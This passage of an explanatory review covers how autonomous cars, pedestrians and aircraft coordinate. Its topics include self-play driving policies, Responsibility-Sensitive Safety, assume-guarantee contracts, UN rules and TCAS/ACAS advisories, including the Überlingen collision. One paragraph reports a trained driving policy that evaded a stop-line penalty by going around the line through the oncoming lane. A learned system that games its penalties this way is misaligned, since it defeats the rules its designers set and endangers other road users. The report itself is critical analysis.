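The clearest example comes from 63 scenes in which two cars, both running the policy, approached the same junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who gave way in only one scene. The cars had learned to share the junction, but not in the way people do. With a human driver, a learned car on the main road might stop and wait while the human waits at the stop line, and a learned car on the side road might pull out in front of a human who expects it to stop.

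These cars received no reward for obeying stop lines, and they could observe every nearby car perfectly. Pal and colleagues' finding about noisy perception suggests a possible explanation. A stop line determines who goes first even when drivers can't see each other well, so cars with perfect information need it less. If so, training with realistic sensor errors might produce more familiar rules, though nobody has tested this with the Tartu policy.

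The policy behaved inconsistently at pedestrian crossings. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

Adding a penalty for breaking a rule does not always stop cars from breaking it. The training program penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own side of the road. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations on a standard benchmark, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane.

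### Adding a little human driving

Instead of writing a penalty for every rule, researchers can use recordings to pull a self-play policy towards human habits. In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate recorded driving. They then trained a policy in self-play with an extra term:

loss = self-play loss + λ × D(imitation network ‖ policy)

D measures how much the policy's choices differ from the imitation network's in the same situation. It is especially large when the policy almost never takes an action to which the network gives a high probability. λ sets how much weight D gets. The table shows collisions in 10,000 scenes not used in training.

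| Training | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of recordings | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with 30 hours of recordings | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Imitation, with 52 days of recordings | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Adding half an hour of recordings to self-play cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, and far more data brought little further improvement. The remaining collisions were also milder. With self-play alone, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 2.0% for the best policy trained with recordings. However, with 30 minutes of recordings, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. Journeys also took longer, which the researchers regard as closer to how people drive.

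The recordings came from Waymo's data-collection car, which may have been driving itself, so "human data" is a loose description. The recorded drivers in the test also repeated what they had done when the policy was not there, so they could not brake for a car driving aggressively or misunderstand it, as a person might. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

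Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against the recorded drivers, without self-play. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers and 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Training with human recordings alone therefore has the opposite weakness to self-play, which would matter as robotaxis become more common.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses the same general idea with a much larger model of human driving. The larger model reduces the risk that vehicles learn habits unlike those of human drivers, but engineers have to build and run it first.

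### Pedestrians who learn to wait

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car together with 12 pedestrians on a small simulated map. Each pedestrian had a randomly chosen tendency to cross away from the marked crossings. The critic had access to this tendency during training, but the car did not. The pedestrians learned when to go or wait, while a fixed program planned their routes.

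The researchers correctly report that training together reduced collisions by 30%, from 20% of runs to 14%, but they changed both the car and the pedestrians. Their results for all four pairings, with 500 runs each, show how much each change contributed.

| | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned with a car |
|---|---|---|
| **Car trained alone** | 20% | 16% |
| **Car trained with learning pedestrians** | 16% | 14% |

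With pedestrians who never waited, the improved car reduced collisions by a fifth, which could be due to chance. Replacing the pedestrians without changing the car worked just as well. The training program had rewarded pedestrians for waiting when a car approached at speed, but real pedestrians get no such reward. A manufacturer could therefore expect at most the smaller benefit from the car's own training. Encouragingly, the car still did fairly well with pedestrians it had not trained with, though they followed the same routes and crossing rules as those in training.

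Pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings accounted for 13% of crossings but were involved in 62% of collisions. The car averaged 8.1 m/s within three metres of them, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on marked crossings. However, when the researchers removed all crossings away from the marked places, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. Most of the runs that would have ended in a collision with one of these pedestrians apparently ended in a different collision. When half of all crossings were away from the marked places, 28% of runs ended in a collision.

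Another approach is to train simulated pedestrians to behave like people, without rewarding them for helping the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) gives them human limits on perception and movement, and they reproduce ten patterns documented in real crossings.

### Aircraft in unfamiliar airspace

Roux, Perotto and Picard argued in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that collision avoidance for drones needs policies trained in groups, but they did not train one. They started with a simplified version of ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. Its table of costs covers only two aircraft at a time, so they tried six ways of combining the costs for a group.

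In each simulation, two to eight aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle about 45 km across, at the same altitude and at 800 km/h. Every second, each aircraft could fly straight or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The researchers ran 50,000 simulations for each method and group size.

None of the six methods allowed a near mid-air collision with two aircraft, but all of them did with more. The official method, which adds up the penalties for all neighbours and chooses the action with the lowest total, did worse than choosing actions at random when there were more than three aircraft. With three to five, the best method was a simple priority order, in which an aircraft turned only if it ranked above its nearest neighbour. The experiment shows a serious weakness in rules made for pairs, although real traffic rarely converges on a single point. It provides no evidence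 that a learned policy would do better.

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained such a policy for aircraft that can hover, such as air taxis. Every second, an aircraft could speed up or slow down by 5 knots, or hold its speed. They trained the policy on two routes that crossed at varying angles, with up to 20 aircraft in each simulation, then tested it on three layouts not used in training. The table gives averages per simulation for their best network. "Time too close" is the time aircraft spent within five nautical miles of each other, added up over all pairs.

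| Layout | Near mid-air collisions | Time too close |
|---|---|---|
| Training layout | 0.005 | 1,016 seconds |
| Three routes merging | 0.001 | 30 seconds |
| Merging routes, then a crossing | 0.000 | 97 seconds |
| Random routes, up to 10 aircraft | 0.003 | 1,569 seconds |

The policy coped with new layouts, but the two merging layouts were probably easier than the training one because all their aircraft had a preferred speed of 110 knots, whereas preferred speeds in training ranged from 60 to 120 knots. On the random routes, aircraft spent far longer too close together despite the lighter traffic, and an older network did slightly better on this measure. Aziz and Wei blame the restriction to speed changes, because changing speed alone cannot resolve some encounters.

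The random-route figures also make the policy look somewhat better than it is. If an aircraft was too close to another and could slow to a stop, the simulator could remove it, so it no longer got in the way of others. The airspace was new to the policy, but in all four layouts every aircraft ran that policy and knew exactly where the others were, so it was never tested with aircraft running a different one.

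## What may each vehicle assume about the others, and what does it owe them?

A car cannot assume that an unfamiliar car was trained with it, but it can still drive safely if both cars keep within known limits. Engineers write these limits as assumptions that each vehicle may make about its neighbours and duties that it owes them. For example, a car may assume that the car ahead will not brake harder than 8 m/s², and the car ahead then has a duty not to. The specification works only if, for every assumption, some vehicle has a duty to behave as assumed.

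### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such duties for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built around their formula for following distance. They started from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and reduced it to five rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in dangerously.
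3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see.
5. Avoid any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but this is harmless if they are far enough apart sideways. Each car's required action, called its proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car has closed up behind another, the rear car must brake. If they have drifted together sideways, both must stop drifting. During its reaction time, a car may do anything within set acceleration limits. After that, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the danger has passed.

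Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no two cars on a multi-lane road collide if every car always responds properly. Two cars cannot touch without first becoming dangerously close. The safe distances are large enough that, from that moment, the proper responses either restore a safe distance or stop the cars from getting any closer. The same argument applies each time they become dangerously close again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the lengthwise part of the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

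Junctions need a rule about priority. A car on the main road may drive on normally as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering. But a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction against a red light if it has room to do so.

Cars must also keep a safe distance from pedestrians. Someone standing in a residential street who reacts in half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² could move 50 cm before stopping, so cars must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 m, but its own formula gives only 5.2 m with the same values.

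*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. For example, a car may change lanes even if the car behind then has to slow down a little. Without that permission, a car might never be able to change lanes in heavy traffic.

### When a neighbour breaks an assumption

The proof does not cover a neighbour that breaks the rules. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 39.1 m, which is enough if the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 42 km/h even if the rear car responds properly.

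The fifth rule of RSS gives a partial answer. When a neighbour fails to respond properly, the controlled vehicle must look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking harder or moving aside. In doing so, it predicts that the neighbour will carry on as it is, and it must still meet its duties to everyone else. This will prevent some collisions, but sometimes no such manoeuvre exists, for example when a car is boxed in on a motorway.

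Engineers can also assume worse behaviour from the start, but traffic then flows less freely. The table is for a lane of 5 m long cars travelling at 30 m/s, all keeping exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | 1,950 |
| No limit | 95.3 m | 1,080 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values. That would at least give every manufacturer the same ones and settle who was to blame when a car exceeded them, but it would not prevent the crash.

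IEEE 2846, the main standard on the subject, lists traffic scenarios and sets out the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account in each. The current edition is the 2022 standard with an amendment, 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) dates the amendment to May 2026. IEEE 3321, a companion document from April 2025, gives guidance on choosing and checking values for the assumptions.

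IEEE states that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and that meeting it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A car could make every assumption on the list and still hit a cyclist it mistook for a signpost. The working group's eight voting companies include Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla, whose Cybercab was the third car in the Austin standoff.

### Duties to more than one neighbour

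RSS defines each duty between two cars, so the duties of a car with several neighbours might conflict. Suppose a car is too close to the one ahead and another is too close behind it. With the values used so far, the middle car must brake at 6 m/s² or more for the car ahead and at no more than 8 m/s² for the car behind, so braking at 7 m/s² satisfies both.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties so that they would not conflict. They point out that if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Because their rules include no such duty, a car can work out its duty to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration.

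Merging roads are harder because each road has its own direction. A car between two others might have to keep straight to follow one road and curve to follow the other. RSS solves this by defining each duty as braking, either lengthwise or sideways, relative to the car's own route. Slowing down for one neighbour then does not conflict with stopping a sideways drift towards another.

This answers the objection for cars, but to stay consistent, the rules limit how hard a car may brake. If a child runs out in front while another car is too close behind, the rules do not allow braking at 10 m/s², even if braking at 8 m/s² is not enough to save the child. The solution also works only for vehicles that can stop. The three aircraft in the earlier example could not, and the turn that protected one neighbour endangered another.

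Nor do consistent duties get anyone moving. Three cars that meet at a narrow gap can all do their duty by standing still.

### A contract for the one-lane gap

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish between safety, meaning that something bad never happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. At the one-lane gap, safety means that the two cars are never in the gap together, and liveness means that each eventually gets through. If both cars wait forever, they are safe but don't satisfy liveness.

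An assume-guarantee contract lists what a vehicle assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The contract below uses the convention that the northbound car goes first.

| | Northbound car | Southbound car |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes** | The southbound car will stay out until the northbound car has passed | The northbound car will pass eventually and will not come back |
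| **Guarantees** | It will pass eventually and will not come back | It will stay out until the northbound car has passed, then pass eventually |

Temporal logic is a notation for statements like these about what happens over time. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". Let n and s mean that the northbound and southbound cars are in the gap, and let N and S mean that they have passed through it. The two requirements are:

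- safety: □¬(n ∧ s)
- liveness: ◇N ∧ ◇S

The contract becomes:

- northbound car: □(¬N → ¬s) → (◇N ∧ □(N → ¬n))
- southbound car: □(¬N → ¬s) ∧ [(◇N ∧ □(N → ¬n)) → ◇S]

If both cars keep the contract, they are safe because they are never in the gap at the same time. The southbound car stays out until the northbound car has passed, and by then the northbound car is no longer in the gap.

Liveness, meaning that both cars eventually pass, follows one step at a time. The southbound car stays out whatever the northbound car does, so the northbound car can pass, and then the southbound car can too. The promises must not be circular. If each car promised to pass only after the other had, both could wait forever without breaking their promises.

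The contract has practical weaknesses. If the northbound car breaks down before the gap, the southbound car never moves. A time limit would help, but two cars that started timing at different moments could disagree about whose turn it was. The cars also have to agree that they are at a one-lane gap and on which of them is heading north.

### A protocol for a whole road network

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proves safety and liveness for a network of simulated streets where every car follows the same protocol. The roads are grids of points, and time advances in steps.

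In each step, cars further ahead on a road take their turn first. Each car chooses an intended action using ten ranked rules. Its backup plan is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. Two cars' actions conflict if they would put both cars at the same point or leave the rear car without room to carry out its backup plan.

When a lane change would cause a conflict, the cars compare tokens. A car gains a token for every step in which it makes no progress and loses all its tokens when it moves forward, so the car that has waited longest has priority. ID numbers break ties. A car that may not take its intended action takes its best option straight ahead or brakes.

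The safety proof resembles the one for RSS. Every car starts with a workable backup plan, and the protocol allows only actions that avoid a collision and leave every car's backup plan workable. Every car therefore still has a workable backup plan after each step, and no two cars ever occupy the same point.

Liveness is harder because cars can block each other in a ring, each waiting for the one ahead to move. The proof rules this out by requiring the whole network to contain fewer than M − 1 cars, where M is the number of points on the smallest loop of road, not counting junctions. A city whose smallest block had 40 such points around it could have no more than 38 cars. Cai and colleagues call this limit conservative. They ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the proof allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end, 77% of cars had reached their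 destinations on the straight road, 36% on the grid of small blocks and 43% on the grid of large ones. New cars kept entering, so many of the rest were probably still on their way.

The proof's other requirements make it even less applicable to real streets. It assumes that every car follows the protocol, has the same performance and has access to its neighbours' intentions and token counts, with no communication errors. It also assumes that every junction has traffic lights, that no road has more than two lanes in each direction, and that there are no parked vehicles in the way, pedestrians or cyclists. The two standoffs in Austin and the blocked street in San Francisco would each violate at least one of these conditions. Three years later, Garg and colleagues still listed combined guarantees of safety and liveness as an open problem.

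The work shows what is needed to guarantee progress. Cai and colleagues observe that RSS does not guarantee that any car will reach its destination. The token count provides that guarantee by ensuring that no car loses every dispute.

### Traffic law as formulas

Traffic law already sets many shared expectations for how neighbouring vehicles behave, but it is written for people. Researchers translate it into temporal logic so that a program can check whether a planned path or a recorded journey complies with it.

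For example, *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a draft duty to leave enough space behind the vehicle in front. If another road user temporarily makes this impossible, perhaps by cutting in, the car must restore the distance. Let g mean that the gap is large enough and c that another road user caused the shortfall. One translation is:

□(¬g → (c ∧ ◇≤T g))

In words, the gap may be too small only if someone else caused it, and it must be large enough again within T seconds. A judge can decide afterwards whether a driver dropped back soon enough, but a program needs a value for T and a formula for "large enough". The RSS formula is an obvious candidate.

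Laws also conflict with each other. The 23 Waymos that waited behind a parked van on Brannan Street could not go around it without crossing a double solid line. A rulebook can handle such cases by ranking the rules so that a car breaks a lower-ranked rule only to satisfy a higher-ranked one. The table applies three rules to a similar street.

| Action | Avoid collisions | Stay on your side of the line | Make progress |
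|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pass when the oncoming lane is clear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pass in front of an oncoming car | No | No | Yes |

If the rules are ranked in the order shown, the car waits as long as the van is there. If making progress ranks above not crossing the line, the car passes when the oncoming lane is clear. Neither order lets it pull out in front of an oncoming car. An engineer who finds both orders unsatisfactory can add an exception, such as allowing a car to cross the line after waiting one minute.

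Cai and colleagues arrange their ten rules in tiers and do not rank the rules within a tier. A car chooses the action that satisfies the most rules in the highest tiers. This avoids having to rank every pair of rules, when some may be about equally important.

A ranking also changes what other vehicles can assume. If cars may sometimes cross a solid line, an oncoming driver can no longer assume the lane is empty. The exception is safe only if the car that crosses is fully responsible for staying clear of oncoming traffic.

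### Sharing the correction

Two vehicles on a collision course also have to decide how much each will move. If both make the full correction, they move further than necessary. Both may then detect that the conflict has gone, return to their original courses and recreate the conflict.

In reciprocal avoidance, each of two vehicles makes half the velocity change needed to prevent a collision. Each calculates u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it. One then changes its velocity by u/2 and the other by −u/2. They need no radio link, because both can calculate u from the positions and velocities they observe.

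Suppose two drones are 100 m apart and flying straight at each other at 10 m/s, and they must pass at least 10 m apart. They will meet in five seconds, so they have to separate sideways at 2 m/s. Each moves to its right at 1 m/s. If only one of them does this, they pass only 5 m apart. The drones also need the convention of moving right, because in an exact head-on approach left and right work equally well.

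Each neighbour rules out some of the velocities a vehicle could choose, and the vehicle picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. In a dense crowd there may be none left, as happened with the Solution Space Diagram in simulated airspace.

Splitting the maneuver equally also works only if both vehicles can do their half. If two aircraft at the same altitude need to be 600 feet apart vertically in 20 seconds, an equal split would have one climb 300 feet and the other descend 300 feet. But the slow drone described earlier can manage only 167 feet in that time, so the other aircraft has to cover the remaining 433 feet.

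An equal split may also be unreasonable for legal reasons. RSS divides the duty evenly between two cars that drift toward each other, but under RSS a car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the oncoming car. Suppose both are travelling at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and acceleration of up to 2 m/s² while they react. If the car in its proper lane has to brake at only 3 m/s² and the wrong-way car at 6 m/s², they need to be at least 79.5 m apart when they start to react. The car in its proper lane has 50.4 m of that to stop in, and the wrong-way car has 29.1 m.

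Engineers can estimate the shares from recordings of human drivers instead of fixing them in advance. Let γ be the first driver's share, so that the first contributes γu and the second (1 − γ)u. Suppose that in a merge the first driver slows by 3 m/s and the second speeds up by 1 m/s, both compared with what they would have done on an empty road. Then γ is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A network can learn how γ varies with who has priority, who is ahead and how fast each driver is going.

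The learned shares would help a car predict what people will do, but they are a doubtful basis for duties. Nobody can observe what a driver would have done on an empty road, so the estimate depends on a guess. The recordings also include drivers who gave way only because someone bullied them.

Separately learned shares may not add up to the full correction. If two companies' cars each learn to make 40% of it, they leave 20% undone. Requiring each car to make half the correction is less realistic, but every manufacturer can apply that rule without seeing anyone else's data.

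### What regulators require

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law. The other is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale.

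The UN regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives a January date, but UN News expected the wait to be about a month.

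The draft technical regulation gives the car broad duties towards other road users. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the car must try to make it less severe. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair's explanation that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark.

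Much therefore depends on the guidance accompanying the rules, which officials were still revising in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises several proposals. Britain proposed clarifying that the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably still allows a car to join a motorway or wait to turn, even though others have to adjust their speed. Another proposal would require manufacturers to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the automated system contributed, to show what they had changed. The European Commission proposed that tests include a broad range of real behaviour by other road users.

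None of this requires two manufacturers to use the same numbers. Each can choose its own limit for how hard a neighbour will brake, defend it in its safety case and win approval. The Austin standoffs would be hard to judge under the collision rule because there was no collision. Under the disruption rule, an assessor would have to decide which of the three cars had behaved unreasonably. The UN working group has put interactions with other road users on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

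The older UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane. Under the text in the legal database Lexploria, the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation also deals with collisions that a car can avoid "without causing another one", which is close to the fifth rule of RSS. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

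In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had considered a similar standard and two others: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Their report also discussed whether risk is distributed fairly. This matters to other road users because a fleet could reduce the total number of injuries while causing more of them among cyclists. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

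The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving as of March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general federal safety standards, and states set the traffic laws. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. American officials helped draft the global technical regulation, but Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt it into law.

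## Should vehicles agree on manoeuvres by fixed rule, by signal or through a central service?

Two vehicles can both meet their duties of care without having agreed which of them should move, or which way. They can agree by applying the same fixed rule to what each observes, by signalling to each other, or by following a central service that plans for all vehicles.

| Method | What it needs | Where it works best | Typical failure |
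|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Both vehicles know the rule and observe the same situation | Two strangers meet and one clearly has priority | They observe slightly different situations and make clashing moves |
| Signal | Compatible radios | Two equipped vehicles have only seconds to act | One vehicle is silent, or does something other than what it signalled |
| Central service | A working link and plans that hold | Operators can plan minutes or hours ahead | The service fails, or a vehicle outside it turns up |

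### Rules that need no radio

Right-of-way rules in the air are much the same worldwide, so a pilot can apply them when meeting an unfamiliar aircraft. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. When two converge, the one with the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. An overtaking aircraft keeps clear by moving to the right.

The rules, however, are written for pairs of vehicles. If three aircraft converge on a point from evenly spaced directions, each must give way to the one on its right and also hold its course for the one on its left, and it cannot do both. Four cars that reach a priority-to-the-right junction together have a similar problem.

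A computer can apply a more precise rule. Let s be the position of aircraft A relative to aircraft B, with x measured eastwards and y northwards, and let v be A's velocity relative to B. A calculates

c = s_x v_y − s_y v_x

The sign of c gives the direction in which the line between the two aircraft is rotating. When B does the same calculation from its own side, s and v both change sign, but the minus signs cancel in each product, so B gets the same c. If both aircraft manoeuvre to make the line rotate faster in that direction, the effects of their manoeuvres add up. When they meet nearly head-on, this means both turn right if c is positive and both turn left if it is negative.

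Suppose A is flying east and B is flying west, each at 300 knots, and B is ten nautical miles ahead of A and half a mile to its left. Then s is (−10, −0.5), v is (600, 0) and c is 300. Both turn right, and each turn widens the half-mile gap. In an exact head-on approach c is zero, so the rule also needs a default, such as turning right.

César Muñoz, Anthony Narkawicz and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved rules of this kind with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved general conditions that a manoeuvre must satisfy, so two manufacturers can use different software and still be compatible if both meet those conditions.

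This rule requires both aircraft to calculate the same sign for c. If they are due to pass 50 feet apart and their position errors are around 100 feet, A may calculate a positive c and B a negative one. A then turns right, B turns left, and both swerve to the same side. The "closer car first" rule failed in the same way. The opinion-guided cars corrected the error, but aircraft seconds from a collision may not have time to do so.

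### How one airliner climbs and the other descends

Engineers in the late 1950s and early 1960s tried to build collision avoidance systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to a booklet by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, these systems proved impractical, partly because two aircraft need a reliable radio link, such as the one in TCAS II, to choose complementary manoeuvres.

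The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains how the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) works. Each unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, radios that reply with an identity and usually an altitude. Pilots call the system's instructions resolution advisories.

To choose a direction, the unit predicts how far apart the aircraft will pass if its own pilot climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute after the usual five-second delay. It normally selects the direction that gives the larger distance, but it is biased against crossing the neighbour's altitude. Suppose the neighbour is flying level, 200 feet higher and 25 seconds away. A climb would take the aircraft about 300 feet above the neighbour, and a descent about 700 feet below, so the unit selects the descent.

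The unit then sends the neighbour a message that rules out the same choice, in this case "do not pass below". If the neighbour's unit has not yet chosen, it has to choose upwards. The two units usually detect the danger at slightly different moments, so the first to act decides for both. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a misleading word for this, because each unit only announces its intention.

Occasionally both units select an advisory at the same instant, and both may select a climb. Every transponder has its own 24-bit number, and the aircraft with the lower number keeps its advisory. The other unit detects the clash and reverses its advisory, usually about a second later. The number can be unrelated to the encounter because a tie-break only has to give both aircraft the same result.

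An advisory can also reverse because it is not working, such as when the neighbour has moved the wrong way. The unit with the lower number checks this every second and may reverse its advisory once per encounter, which forces the other unit to reverse too. Pilots hear, for example, "descend, descend NOW" and should start to respond within two and a half seconds.

EUROCONTROL measured how this works in practice, using 12 months of radar recordings from the late 2010s that covered just over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. TCAS II issued advisories in 1,072 encounters, but both aircraft received one in only 16% of them. Often one aircraft's manoeuvre was enough. In 1.1% of the encounters, the two aircraft passed within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally. The recordings cannot show how close they would have come without TCAS II.

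### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS II issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS II. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the advisories and repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

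The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass below a level Boeing, while TCAS II directed it to climb above a descending one. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. This resembles two fleets with opposite conventions meeting at the one-lane gap, except that these crews had the same equipment but lacked a shared understanding of which instruction took priority. German investigators found that the international rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory.

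Seventeen months earlier, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 had nearly collided over Japan. The 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS II advisory to climb, while the DC-10's crew followed their own advisory to descend. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 of the 677 people on board the two aircraft.

A reversal could have helped at Überlingen. If TCAS II had told the Boeing to climb, the aircraft would have moved apart even though the Tupolev was disobeying its advisory. But version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases of this in European airspace over the next five years.

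Version 7.1 corrects the fault. If only one aircraft is responding properly, the system reverses that aircraft's advisory, regardless of which has the lower number, and changes the other's advisory to match what the other is already doing. It can do this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. The first advisories at Überlingen came about 36 seconds before the collision, so the system would have had 22 seconds in which to reverse them.

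Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and a controller who hears of an advisory must stop directing the aircraft involved. But in EUROCONTROL's recordings, pilots followed only 55% of initial advisories correctly after eight seconds. In the other cases they did not respond, responded too weakly or too strongly, or moved in the wrong direction. If two crews' responses were independent, both would respond correctly only about 30% of the time. A weak response still helps, but a signalling system cannot rely on a vehicle doing what it signalled.

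### What ACAS X changed

ACAS X keeps TCAS II's messages and tie-break, so aircraft with either system can coordinate. It replaces the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory with the optimised table described earlier. It also makes more use of ADS-B, a broadcast in which an aircraft reports its own position and speed. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, checks these reports by interrogating the other aircraft before basing an advisory on them.

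ACAS Xa improves on TCAS II most when coordination breaks down. In a European validation study reported by EUROCONTROL, it improved safety by 16–24% over TCAS II when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. One likely reason for the larger safety gain is that ACAS Xa allows for a range of movements by the other aircraft, whereas TCAS II projects a single path. ACAS Xa can also reverse an advisory as soon as it calculates that a reversal is better, without the minimum waiting times in TCAS II.

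| Version | Designed for | Coordinates with | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu | Approved in Europe, with no date for the first equipped aircraft |
| ACAS Xo | Airliners on closely spaced parallel approaches | As ACAS Xa | Approved in Europe, but without operating rules |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Airliners vertically, other ACAS Xu drones vertically and horizontally | Standard published in 2020, not approved in Europe |
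| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Other small drones, through a radio link that does not yet exist | Standard published in 2022, not approved in Europe |

TCAS II was still the system in everyday use, on at least 25,000 aircraft. A European Union regulation (2025) requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but exempts drones.

### Splitting a crowd into pairs

Fewer than 1% of advisories involve several threats at once. When one does, TCAS II first looks for a single manoeuvre that takes the aircraft above all of them or below all of them. If there isn't one, it may combine instructions so that the aircraft passes above one threat and below another. It exchanges messages with each threat aircraft separately, and no unit plans for the whole group.

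Optimised systems have the same difficulty because their tables cover only two aircraft. Slides from SISL, a Stanford research laboratory, describe splitting the group into pairs, scoring every action against each neighbour, and then combining the scores. The program can consider only the closest neighbour, or it can judge each action by its worst score against any neighbour. The official ACAS Xu method, described earlier, adds the penalties up. Each method chooses the action with the lowest resulting penalty, and the invented penalties in this table show that all three can choose different actions.

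| Action | Penalty from the closest neighbour | Penalty from the other neighbour | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 60 | 0 | **60** | 60 |
| Stay level | 35 | 35 | 70 | **35** |
| Descend | **5** | 80 | 85 | 80 |

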